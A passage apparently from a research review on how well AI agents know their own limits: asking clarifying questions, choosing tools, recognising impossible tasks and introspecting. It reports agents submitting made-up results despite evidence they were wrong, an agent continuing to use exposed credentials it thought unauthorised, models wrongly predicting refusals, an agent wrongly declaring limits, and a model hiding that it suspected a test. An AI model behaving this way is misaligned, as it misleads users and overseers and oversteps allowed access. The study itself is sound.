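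In 42% of the blockers, information is missing, as in a question about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request to filter for countries in the Middle East, which people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for northern California school statistics that names schools in the south. The researchers rejected any blocker whose answer an agent could find in the files or guess from common practice.

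Agents discover most of these gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 cleared up 11% of the blockers when it could read only the database questions, and 61% when it could also access the databases.

Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays the human in the test. It returns the stored answer if a question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". It rejected about 9% of the questions that human checkers had judged relevant. It also rejects very broad questions and addresses at most one blocker at a time, whereas a real colleague who was asked "Is anything in this request unclear?" might explain three things at once. But unlike a real colleague, it always has the answer and replies without delay.

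### Scoring questions

An agent could clear up every blocker by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also count wasted questions. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent clears up. Ask-F1 combines the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each clear up a different blocker. Its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that cleared up the same four blockers with six questions would score 73%.

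Ask-F1 can still be higher for the less useful agent. On a task with five blockers, an agent that asks one good question and guesses the other four details has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent that asks 50 questions and clears up all five blockers has an Ask-F1 of only 18%, but it alone can finish the task correctly. Ask-F1 therefore needs to be read alongside the share of tasks completed.

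How often an agent should ask questions depends on how much they burden the person answering. Suppose a developer needs two minutes to answer a question and 60 minutes to repair the damage from a wrong assumption. The agent should ask whenever the chance that it would guess wrong is above 1 in 30. If each interruption also breaks her concentration for ten minutes, the threshold rises to 1 in 5. The burden is greater when the person answering is already overloaded, as Waymo's remote staff were during the San Francisco power cut.

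### A drop from 91% to 39%

Each agent had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. The table compares results when the request included all the necessary details with results when the agent had to ask for the missing ones.

| | Passed with full information | Passed with the option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | | |
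| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
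| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

These agents had the skill to do most of the tasks but didn't get the information they needed. Part of the drop, though, comes from the test's rule that an agent must clear up every blocker to pass. An agent that clears up each blocker 61% of the time would clear up all four in about 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39% on the database questions. A developer whose requests usually have one gap instead of four would see a much smaller drop.

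The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, too few to clear up four blockers even if every question had been perfect. Gemini asked 6.6, but only about a third addressed a blocker. Claude asked 4.7 questions per software task, and about three-quarters of them did not address a blocker.

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort the failures by cause. In 20 of Claude's failures on the database questions, it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of those 20, it had explicit evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it when it could have asked. Twenty is a small sample, but larger tests have found the same pattern.

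GPT-5.5, which came out later, passed 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database questions. It did far better than the earlier models on software, but it resolved only a little over half of the blockers in each set.

### Training an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned up to one more point, proportional to the share of blockers it had found.

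In the example with five blockers, an agent that finds four of them with six questions scores 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.8 points. If it takes 50 questions to find the same four, it scores 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, below the zero it would get for asking nothing. Each new blocker adds 0.5 points in total and each miss subtracts 0.1, so a question raises the expected score if it has a better than one-in-six chance of finding a new blocker.

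After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more precise questions, found more blockers and completed more of the 30 held-out tasks. A model trained only on database questions also improved on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that training taught something general about noticing gaps. But each field had only 30 test tasks, so one extra success raises the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points.

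The training also sets the same penalty for every question, so the agent would interrupt some users too often and others too rarely. A model with a fixed threshold for answering has a similar problem.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to ask for missing passwords or access.

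Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also give an agent more it could ask about, so an agent with no such sense might show the same increase.

Data from outside Anthropic are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and objected to or corrected its work in another 46%. Baumann and colleagues note that the 3% figure is much lower than Anthropic's, but they don't explain the difference.

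The 46% includes users who changed their minds and users who reported ordinary bugs, so it doesn't measure how often the agent should have asked a question. A language model did the labelling, and in a check on 100 messages it agreed with people 79% of the time on whether a message was an objection. The sample is also unusual, since about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Anthropic's data gives more direct evidence of when the agent could have asked. In that data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which the agent could have requested.

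Users in the *SWE-chat* data often interrupted the agent just after it had finished a plan. The command that ends the planning stage was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions, although it made up only 0.1% of all actions. Showing a plan can therefore partly serve the purpose of a question, by giving the user a chance to correct the agent. If the plan includes "count orders above €500 as large", the shop owner can correct the figure even if the agent never noticed that it was guessing.

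Newer models seem to ask more often, but many of their questions are poor. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave out some of what they want. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said.

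An agent can ask a reasonable question and still get an answer that doesn't fit the task. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All the simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every attempt failed. Across the benchmark, 9% of the answers conflicted with the task. Cases with a conflicting answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the rest.

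Timing matters as well. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 300 workplace sessions in which 72% of first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the work. Later and repeated questions brought diminishing returns. In the shop owner's case, for example, asking what counts as a large order saves less work once the agent has written most of the report.

One remedy is to make the decision with a separate procedure instead of the agent's general judgement. *CONTRA* (2026) adds a procedure that looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves and filters out the rest. On a test of unclear coding requests, it found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did with the same model.

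### Tools an agent needs and tools it doesn't

An agent with a search engine, a calculator and a translation service has to judge when its own knowledge is enough. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces KAware, which tests this judgement in 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks need outside tools, such as those that require live data. Others, such as summarising a text, need none. The rest are mixed, such as a request for the capital of France and today's weather there.

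The researchers ran each task in two ways. In one, the agent couldn't carry out the task and only listed the tools it would need. In the other, it worked normally and the researchers recorded which tools it used. They scored each list by dividing the number of correct tools on it by the number of different tools on either that list or the correct one.

Suppose the question about France needs only a weather service. An agent that lists only that scores 1 for knowing. If it then uses the weather service, a search engine and an encyclopaedia, it scores 1/3 for acting. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which would be 0.5 here. When a task needs no tools, the agent scores 1 if it lists or uses none and 0 otherwise.

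An ordinary pass rate can miss a lot of unnecessary tool use. Qwen3-max passed 96% of the tasks that needed no tools, but it used at least one unnecessary tool on about 81% of these tasks, and its combined score on them was only 15.5%. The table shows how often four models made the right judgement on these tasks and how often they acted correctly.

| | Right on both | Judged correctly but used a tool | Judged wrongly but used no tool | Wrong on both | Passed |
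|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 39% | 3% | 3% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 3% | 42% | 8% | 47% | 96% |
| Qwen3-max | 6% | 7% | 12% | 75% | 96% |

Qwen3-max usually judged that it needed a tool and used one, so its behaviour mostly matched its mistaken judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged that it needed no tool on 45% of the tasks, but then used one on nearly all of those. Better self-knowledge might help Qwen3-max but would do little for Claude, which often failed to act on correct judgements.

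On tasks that did need tools, some models made the opposite error and failed to use tools they had correctly named. Qwen3-235B scored 99% for naming the right tools but only 57% for using them. A version that reasons step by step scored 98% and 97%, so reasoning seems to have nearly closed this gap. But reasoning didn't stop models from using tools they had just called unnecessary.

Li and colleagues report that self-awareness is associated with success overall, but the last column of the table shows the opposite. GPT-5 was by far the best at recognising and avoiding unnecessary tools, yet it passed far fewer of these tasks than Qwen3-max or Claude. Perhaps some of the "unnecessary" calls were useful. An agent that can translate a contract by itself may still do it better after checking a dictionary. The test uses the same labels for which tools are needed for every model, so it doesn't measure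 whether a particular model would have succeeded without a tool.

The paper also finds that models with higher combined scores made fewer tool calls on these tasks, with a correlation of −0.75. The correlation is partly true by definition, since any tool call on such a task lowers the score.

The two errors affect the person very differently. An extra search usually takes a few seconds and costs a little money. An agent that skips the weather service and makes up a forecast gives the person a false answer with no sign that it is false.

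### Tasks that can't be done

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, studied tasks that no agent could complete as requested. The researchers, at the software company Salesforce, split the ability to deal with them into three parts:

- *Know* means judging correctly whether the task can be done.
- *Act* means going ahead if it can and stopping if it can't.
- *Hold* means keeping a correct judgement when someone questions it, and correcting a wrong one.

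The tests paired tasks that an agent could do with altered versions that it couldn't. In one altered version, the agent had to recover eleven records from a computer when only five had ever existed. Half of the tests were command-line jobs like this from Terminal-Bench, and the other half involved handling customers' orders in a simulated online shop. The pairs matter because an agent that refused everything would get every altered task right but be useless.

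The test concerns whether a task is possible, not whether the agent will succeed at it. If a coding agent forecasts a 10% chance of success, the job could be very hard, or it could be one that nobody could do. A developer might give a very hard job to a better agent, but she has to change the request if the job is impossible.

Under the strict score, an agent handled a blocked task correctly only if it identified the real obstacle, did not invent a result, filed a formal notice that it was stopping, and gave the right reason. Before any improvements, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks (84.4%) but handled only 26 correctly (40.6%).

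The strict score would fail an agent that explained the problem in an ordinary message, which a person could have read, but didn't create the required file, so not all of the difference is reckless behaviour. The figures don't show how many of the 28 cases were like this and how many involved a made-up result. Chen and colleagues describe the gap as a measurement and don't claim to know how far recognising an obstacle causes an agent to stop.

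In one version of the test, the surrounding software could file the notice automatically. Correct notices appeared for 53 of the 64 tasks, but the model had written none of them. A shop owner wouldn't care which part of the product produced the notice that her records were missing, as long as it was right. But a company that counted those notices as the model's own decisions would be wrong to rely on them continuing when it moved the model to other software.

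### Changing the software around the model

The researchers then tried to improve GPT-5.5's behaviour without retraining the model, by changing its harness, the software that gives it instructions, runs its tools and decides when it is finished. A second copy of GPT-5.5 read the records of past attempts and proposed changes. In each of eight rounds it made three proposals, and the researchers kept a new version only if it scored higher than the current one.

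On the command-line tasks, the first successful proposal rewrote the instructions, removed an existing self-check and added a check, before the agent finished, on whether the task was possible. Later ones added a safeguard for the files and other resources that a task refers to.

One search rewarded only the correct handling of blocked tasks. On the tasks used for the search, it raised the strict score from 45% to 94% for command-line work and from 42% to 61% in the shop. A separate search also rewarded completing possible tasks, with equal credit. The strict score rose less, from 53% to 77% for command-line work and from 41% to 52% in the shop. But the share of possible tasks completed also rose, from 56% to 72% for command-line work and from 41% to 62.5% in the shop.

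The shop results were much weaker on new tasks. The last column gives the AUROC for the model's stated probability that a task was possible, which the researchers collected separately.

| Harness | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Possible tasks completed | AUROC for "is this possible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 0.631 |
| Chosen on blocked tasks only | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 | 0.858 |
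| Chosen on both kinds | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 | 0.825 |

When the harness was chosen using only blocked tasks, the model became much better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones, as measured by AUROC. But it handled no more of the impossible tasks correctly and completed fewer than half as many of the possible ones. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC would have thought the agent had become a better teammate.

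### Why rewarding refusal alone reduced useful work

If an evaluation contains only impossible tasks, a change can damage ordinary work without lowering the agent's score. Suppose a new instruction makes the agent check every order three times before changing anything, so it often runs out of time. Customers exchanging shoes then often don't get the new pair, but the results on blocked tasks don't get worse, because the agent shouldn't change anything in those anyway. A search that counts only blocked tasks could keep this instruction, while one that also counts completed exchanges would probably reject it.

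In the shop, the agent wrongly refused none of the 32 possible tasks, so the lost work came from something other than formal refusals. The paper doesn't identify the cause. Across 45 possible command-line tasks, each run three times, the agent with the refusal-only harness completed 56% and wrongly refused 4.4%. With the harness chosen on both kinds of task, it completed 64% and wrongly refused 0.7%. Wrong refusals account for less than half of the difference in completed work, even if the agent would otherwise have completed every task it wrongly refused.

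An agent can also seriously hold back a real project by concluding too early that something can't be done. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a person and a coding agent working to speed up low-level code. The agent asserted a limit or an impossibility 126 times in its messages. Every large improvement came after the person asked a question that rejected such a limit or moved the work to another part of the software, and none came after the person supplied information the agent lacked. This is a single project, and many of the 126 limits may have been real. But the agent needed someone to question its conclusions, rather than supply missing details as in HiL-Bench.

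### How little carried over

The strict score of 94% came from the same tasks that the researchers had used to choose the harness. They ran each proposed version only once per task, so picking the best of many scores favoured versions that got lucky. A harness can also fit the quirks of those 64 tasks without helping on others. The researchers have not fully tested the chosen command-line versions on new blocked tasks, so nobody knows how much of the rise from 45% to 94% would carry over to them.

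The agent had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared late. In one type of shop task, everything looks normal until the agent opens the records and finds, for example, that the order belongs to a different customer. On 11 new tasks of this type, the agent handled none correctly with any of the three harnesses, even under a more lenient score that ignored its reason for stopping. These obstacles most resemble HiL-Bench's blockers, which agents also discover only during the work.

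### Asking the agent to think again

To test whether the agent would stick to its judgement, the researchers added one neutral request to reconsider when it was about to finish. In the shop, the agent corrected 58% of its wrong judgements about whether a task was possible, but it also abandoned 2.5% of its right ones. At those rates, an agent that started with 60 right judgements out of 100 would end with about 82.

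This looks like an easy improvement, but the effect may depend on the setting. In command-line work, none of the runs in which the agent had failed to stop met the standard after the request, though the researchers applied a stricter test then than before it. The request also led the agent to refuse about 2% of the tasks it could have done in the command-line work and 3.5% in the shop. A polite request also puts less pressure on the agent than a frustrated customer who insists five times that the order must be there.

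### Recognising a limit without acting on it

Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 tasks, and 20 of them can't be done. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured before any improvements, the agent recognises the obstacle in about 17 of those 20 and handles about 8 correctly. If it submits a result for the other 12 anyway, the developer has to find them among 92 results that look finished.

A second agent might recognise only eight of the obstacles but stop properly each time it does. The developer would then receive the same eight notices and the same 12 bad results. The first agent has much better monitoring, but recognising more obstacles saves her no work unless the agent then stops or she learns of them in some other way.

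The person could learn of an obstacle if the surrounding software searched the agent's working notes for signs of one and alerted her. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the agent would supply the monitoring and the person the control. The alert would have to arrive before the agent did something she couldn't undo. Chen and colleagues point to OpenAI's investigation of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent acknowledged that using some exposed login details might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

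## What language models can say about themselves

An agent that reports missing records has judged a single task. Its partner may also want to know what the agent is generally good at, or whether something has gone wrong inside it. The agent can answer the first question from its self-model, a standing picture of what it is and what it can usually do. To answer the second, it has to introspect, much as Unit 7, the lunch-delivery robot, reads its own motor current.

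Suppose an archivist uses a language model to transcribe a museum's old letters. If the model could accurately report that it reads typed letters well and handwriting poorly, she could ask it which transcripts to check. If it could detect that a name from an earlier letter was distorting its reading of the current one, it could warn her. But she might also learn both things without asking the model, by recording its past results and comparing some transcripts with the originals.

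### Which model it is

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were. Each could give several guesses, with probabilities. The models could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus for Claude) or their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). Variengien published this on 5 December 2026 as "quick experimental results", so the details could change in a larger test.

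The models answered without a system prompt, the instructions that a product places before the conversation. In an ordinary chat product, the system prompt tells the model which version it is. Without one, a model may lack self-location even if it knows many facts about Opus 5. An engineer can fix this by adding one line of text that tells the model which version it is.

Knowing its name gives a model little information about its abilities, though. Variengien also asked models to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Fable is a much stronger model.

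The models hardly changed their estimates when they could browse the web and write code to test themselves. Most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must be a model released after that date, an inference that anyone with a list of release dates could make.

Variengien suspects that a model's picture of itself comes mainly from text about earlier models, and much less from the huge number of hard tasks it solved during training. This is plausible, since nobody could have reviewed a new model before it existed. But developers may also train models to describe themselves modestly, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

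These low estimates are compatible with the overconfidence that coding agents show on particular tasks. A model could easily place itself among the models of two years ago and still overestimate the chance that each of its bug fixes will work.

A poor self-model matters most when the model divides up the work. Suppose Fable transcribes 90% of difficult letters correctly and Haiku 60%, and Fable has to divide 100 of them between the two. If Fable believes they are equally good and splits the letters evenly, the museum gets 75 correct transcripts instead of the 90 it would get if Fable transcribed them all. The archivist can prevent this by giving Fable both success rates.

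Models also have trouble recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), only four of ten models ever named themselves as the author of a text, and accuracy was rarely above chance. The models tended to name GPT or Claude instead, often because they associated good writing with those families. When several agents edit one document, the version history is a much better guide to who wrote what than the agents' own answers.

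### Predicting its own behaviour

Earlier tests of self-knowledge covered a wide range of abilities. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) describes the Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024, which asked models to state facts about themselves, identify text they had generated, and follow instructions that required such self-knowledge. Researchers later found that models trained to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked.

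Later work makes these self-descriptions look less dependable. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of four open models while the models answered a questionnaire about risk or did a risk-taking task. The alterations that changed the models' self-reports were largely separate from those that changed their behavior, so an agent could become more reckless without describing itself differently.

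Ezra and colleagues used three tasks to test whether 15 models could predict their own responses. Guessing would score 50% on each task.

In the association task, a model listed five words that it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it saw candidate words and had to pick out those that had been on its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified about 63% of the candidates correctly. That figure may overstate its ability, because most candidates had not been on the list, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored above 50%.

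The refusal task used about 1,000 questions, some harmless and some that models are supposed to decline. The model predicted whether it would answer each question, and later judged whether its actual response had answered it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the study, predicted correctly only 32% of the time. For nearly all the models, most errors were on questions they predicted they would decline but then answered. A person who asked such a model "Can you help with this?" would often be told no and take the work elsewhere, even though the model would have helped.

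In the difficulty task, a model sorted four exam questions from easiest to hardest for itself, then answered them. The researchers ranked the questions by its answers, counting right answers as easier than wrong ones and shorter attempts as easier than longer ones. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%. Models that reasoned step by step answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.1% for similar models that didn't, but their rankings were no better (68.3% against 68.7%). As in the tests by Kadavath and colleagues, the questions' general difficulty could explain much of these ranking scores.

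All 15 models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones. The lack of any clear link between general ability and self-prediction is more interesting, because it suggests that a stronger model won't automatically be better at predicting its own behavior.

### Rating its skill at a type of task

The archivist might ask the model how good it is at a whole category of work. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of self-rating on 31 datasets about subjects like income, diabetes and flight delays. Four models read a description of each task and rated their own skill, for example from 1 to 5. They then made predictions, such as each person's chance of having diabetes. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which for the diabetes task measures how well the predictions separated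 people with diabetes from people without it.

The smaller models' ratings of their own skill had almost no relationship to their scores. GPT-4o, the largest of the four, rated itself somewhat more accurately. Ren and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation of each model's predictions for many people, and this spread was more informative than the self-ratings for every model. If a model gives everyone a chance between 48% and 52%, it probably can't tell them apart. The spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores across tasks, and 27% for a small Llama model. It can be calculated without knowing any right answers, but models still scored badly on some tasks with a wide spread.

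How well a model did at similar tasks was a surprisingly weak guide to how well it would do at a given one. Each model also predicted other columns of the same data, such as a person's age instead of their income. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in scores. The rest was between tasks on the same dataset, partly because some columns are harder for any method to predict. Comparing the model with a conventional program trained on the right answers raised the share explained by the dataset to 53%. The model was better at some subjects than others, but a user can't infer its error rate from the subject alone.

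### Adding a thought and asking about it

A model can describe its inner workings fluently whether or not it has any access to them. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that one model's explanation of the process behind its own creative writing isn't a valid example of introspection. People have written a great deal about how they write, and a model can draw on that.

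To test for introspection, a researcher therefore needs to know what is happening inside the model and compare it with the report. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a way to do this in 2025, which Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) likens to neurosurgery. In outline, concept injection works as follows:

1. The researcher finds the internal pattern for a concept, such as bread. One way is to record the model's activity (a long list of numbers) on text about bread and subtract its typical activity on other text.
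2. The researcher asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The question doesn't mention bread.
3. While the model responds, the researcher adds the pattern to its activity at one of its layers, the successive stages of its processing.
4. The researcher compares the response with those from trials in which nothing was added.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that models could sometimes notice when a researcher injected a pattern representing a concept into their activations, and could name the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best, but they named the concept only about 20% of the time, according to the press report *LLMs show a "highly unreliable" capacity to describe their own internal processes*. Opus 4.1 reached 42% when asked whether it was experiencing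 anything unusual. The effect disappeared if the researcher injected the pattern at too early or too late a layer.

The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, according to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own neural activations* (2026). That is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. If 10 of the archivist's 1,000 sessions involved a real internal fault, and the model detected faults as well as it detects injections, it would catch two of the 10. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, it would also raise about 30 alarms in sessions without a fault, so she would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

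In some of Lindsey's other experiments, which are closer to ordinary work, researchers inserted words into a model's reply as if the model had produced them. Some models could tell these words from their own by using a trace of what they had intended to say. This ability could help an agent notice that someone had edited its notes. Lindsey describes models' overall capacity for introspection as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

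### Other ways to get a "yes"

A correct report doesn't prove that the model detected a change in its own state, because the added pattern could produce the same words through a simpler mechanism.

| What could produce "Yes, it's about bread" | A test for it |
|---|---|
| The disturbance makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything | Ask unrelated questions to which the right answer is "no" |
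| The pattern makes the word "bread" more likely in any sentence | Test whether the model can detect the change as well as name the word |
| The model notices that something is odd, but not that the oddity is internal | Compare injections with strange text in the question |

*Introspection or entropy* applies the test with unrelated questions and concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, a general shift towards "yes" entirely explained the apparent detections. The 100 trials without an injection can't rule this out for Claude, because the injection itself would cause the shift. A model is less likely to pass by accident if it must also name the concept, but one pushed towards both "yes" and "bread" could still pass.

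*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a convincing test of introspection. The test must not be solvable from the input alone, and it must require the model to represent its own internal state, in addition to the representations it uses for the task. In the paper's experiments, models could not reliably tell a change injected into their internal activity from a change to the input. They seemed to detect that something was abnormal without detecting where. In another test, models predicted labels calculated from their own internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

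Results for larger open models are mixed. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success on the strict test, which requires the model to both detect the injection and name it. The same post cites a replication in which other large open models could detect an anomaly without identifying it.

A model may also deny something that its internal activity shows. *Latent Introspection* (2026) studied an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When researchers injected concepts into the model, it denied this in its replies, although its middle layers contained clear signs of having detected the injections. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, detection in its replies rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. This rise is hard to explain by a general tendency to say "yes", because false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.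 Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, about 1.05 bits instead of 0.61, though perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take 3.17 bits.

A model's denials can depend on something as superficial as formatting. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight small open models with and without the chat template, the standard markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The models added disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" more often with the template and used phrases like "I feel" more often without it. A partner can't learn much about the model's condition from either kind of phrase.

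Training can improve a model's scores, but perhaps only on the test it was trained for. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model, which then detected every injection and named 84% of the injected concepts. Training it only to detect injections did little to help it name the concepts, and neither kind of training helped much with other tasks, such as controlling its internal activity on request. A model trained to report injected words might be no better at reporting that it had misread a letter.

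In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research and reran the experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they have learned to describe themselves, which can hide a real ability and complicate scoring.

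Defenders of the original results can reply that most of these objections come from tests on open models, whereas the best results came from Claude. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because they can't add patterns to its internal activity. Lindsey also found that results depended on how a model had been trained, so a failure in Llama shows little about Claude. Shiller accepts that outsiders can't settle the matter, but argues that researchers with access must now show that their models are different. That seems fair, since only Anthropic can run the tests in the table on its own models.

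### Whether a partner needs introspection

In a team, a partner needs to know how the system is doing now. The argument for introspection is that past results describe other occasions and only the system has access to its present state, so it has to report that state itself.

A colleague who is too tired to concentrate may have to say so, because nobody else can inspect her brain. Engineers running a language model have another source of information, since they can read every number inside it. A probe can turn the model's internal activity into a confidence estimate without the model reporting anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a separate tool trained to translate this activity into sentences. Anthropic used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model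 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool's training doesn't directly reward accurate explanations, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computing or less. They tested whether models could work out their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. A model might infer from its own rambling paragraph that its temperature is high, but another model could infer the same from that paragraph. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition and still fail this one.

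The stricter definition suits a team well, because a partner also has to compare the model's report with the next best source. For the archivist, that source is her table. Suppose it shows 485 correct transcripts out of 500 typed letters (97%) and 240 out of 300 handwritten ones (80%). She can check the handwritten letters and skip most of the typed ones without relying on the model's report about itself. The table needs separate rows for each version of the model, since an upgrade can make the old figures wrong, but the software that calls the model can record the version automatically.

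There is some evidence that a model knows things about itself that such a record would miss. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a different model trained on examples of that behaviour. However, the predictions were about details such as the second character of an answer. Whether the model will answer a question correctly matters much more to a partner, and Kadavath and colleagues found only a small gap there between what a model knows about itself and what it knows about another model.

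The archivist also can't see inside a commercial model, so the model's own report may be the only account of its internal state she can get. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* argues for training models to explain themselves, partly because a model trained to match its own short explanations should behave more predictably and users could then direct it through those explanations. The paper describes this as an early research programme. Until such training works, the company could run a probe and show her the result, as it already could with a confidence score.

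### Where a record runs out

A table of past results doesn't help with a new kind of task. If the museum receives a box of German letters in an old script that the model has never transcribed there, the 80% for English handwriting is a poor guide, because Ren and colleagues found that success on one task weakly predicted success on neighbouring tasks. The model's own rating may be no better.

The archivist can instead start a new row by having a German reader transcribe 20 letters and comparing them with the model's versions. If 16 match, her best estimate of the model's accuracy is 80%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. That estimate is enough to decide that someone should check these transcripts. A test like this isn't enough when she has only one letter and needs it read today, which is when a reliable self-assessment would be most valuable.

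A fault that arises midway through a session is harder to catch. Suppose that after the 40th letter the model starts replacing every unclear surname with "Hartmann", which appeared in an earlier letter. The table still shows 97%, because it covers hundreds of sessions in which this didn't happen. Concept injection simulates such a fault by disturbing the model's processing without any sign in the question.

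In the laboratory, the company could detect an injection by running the same text through an untouched copy of the model and comparing the internal activity, which would roughly double the computation. The comparison wouldn't help with Hartmann, because the copy would be given the same earlier letters and make the same mistake. A copy given only the current letter might differ on the surname, which would be a useful warning.

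The archivist can also include one letter with a known transcription for every 20 new ones. She will find a fault that spoils every letter within 20 letters, but if it spoils only three in ten, finding it takes almost 60 on average, and she then has to reread everything since the fault began. A model that reliably detected its own faults could save her that work, but the models in the 2025 experiments missed most of the disturbances that researchers planted.

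## What people do with a machine's stated confidence

The archivist could receive an accurate confidence score with every transcript and still check the wrong ones. She might read 90% as certainty, or the model might convey its confidence only through its wording, without giving a number. In the 100-task example, Machine B's confidence helped the team get 97 tasks right only because the person acted on it correctly, which real people often fail to do.

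### What people infer from an explanation

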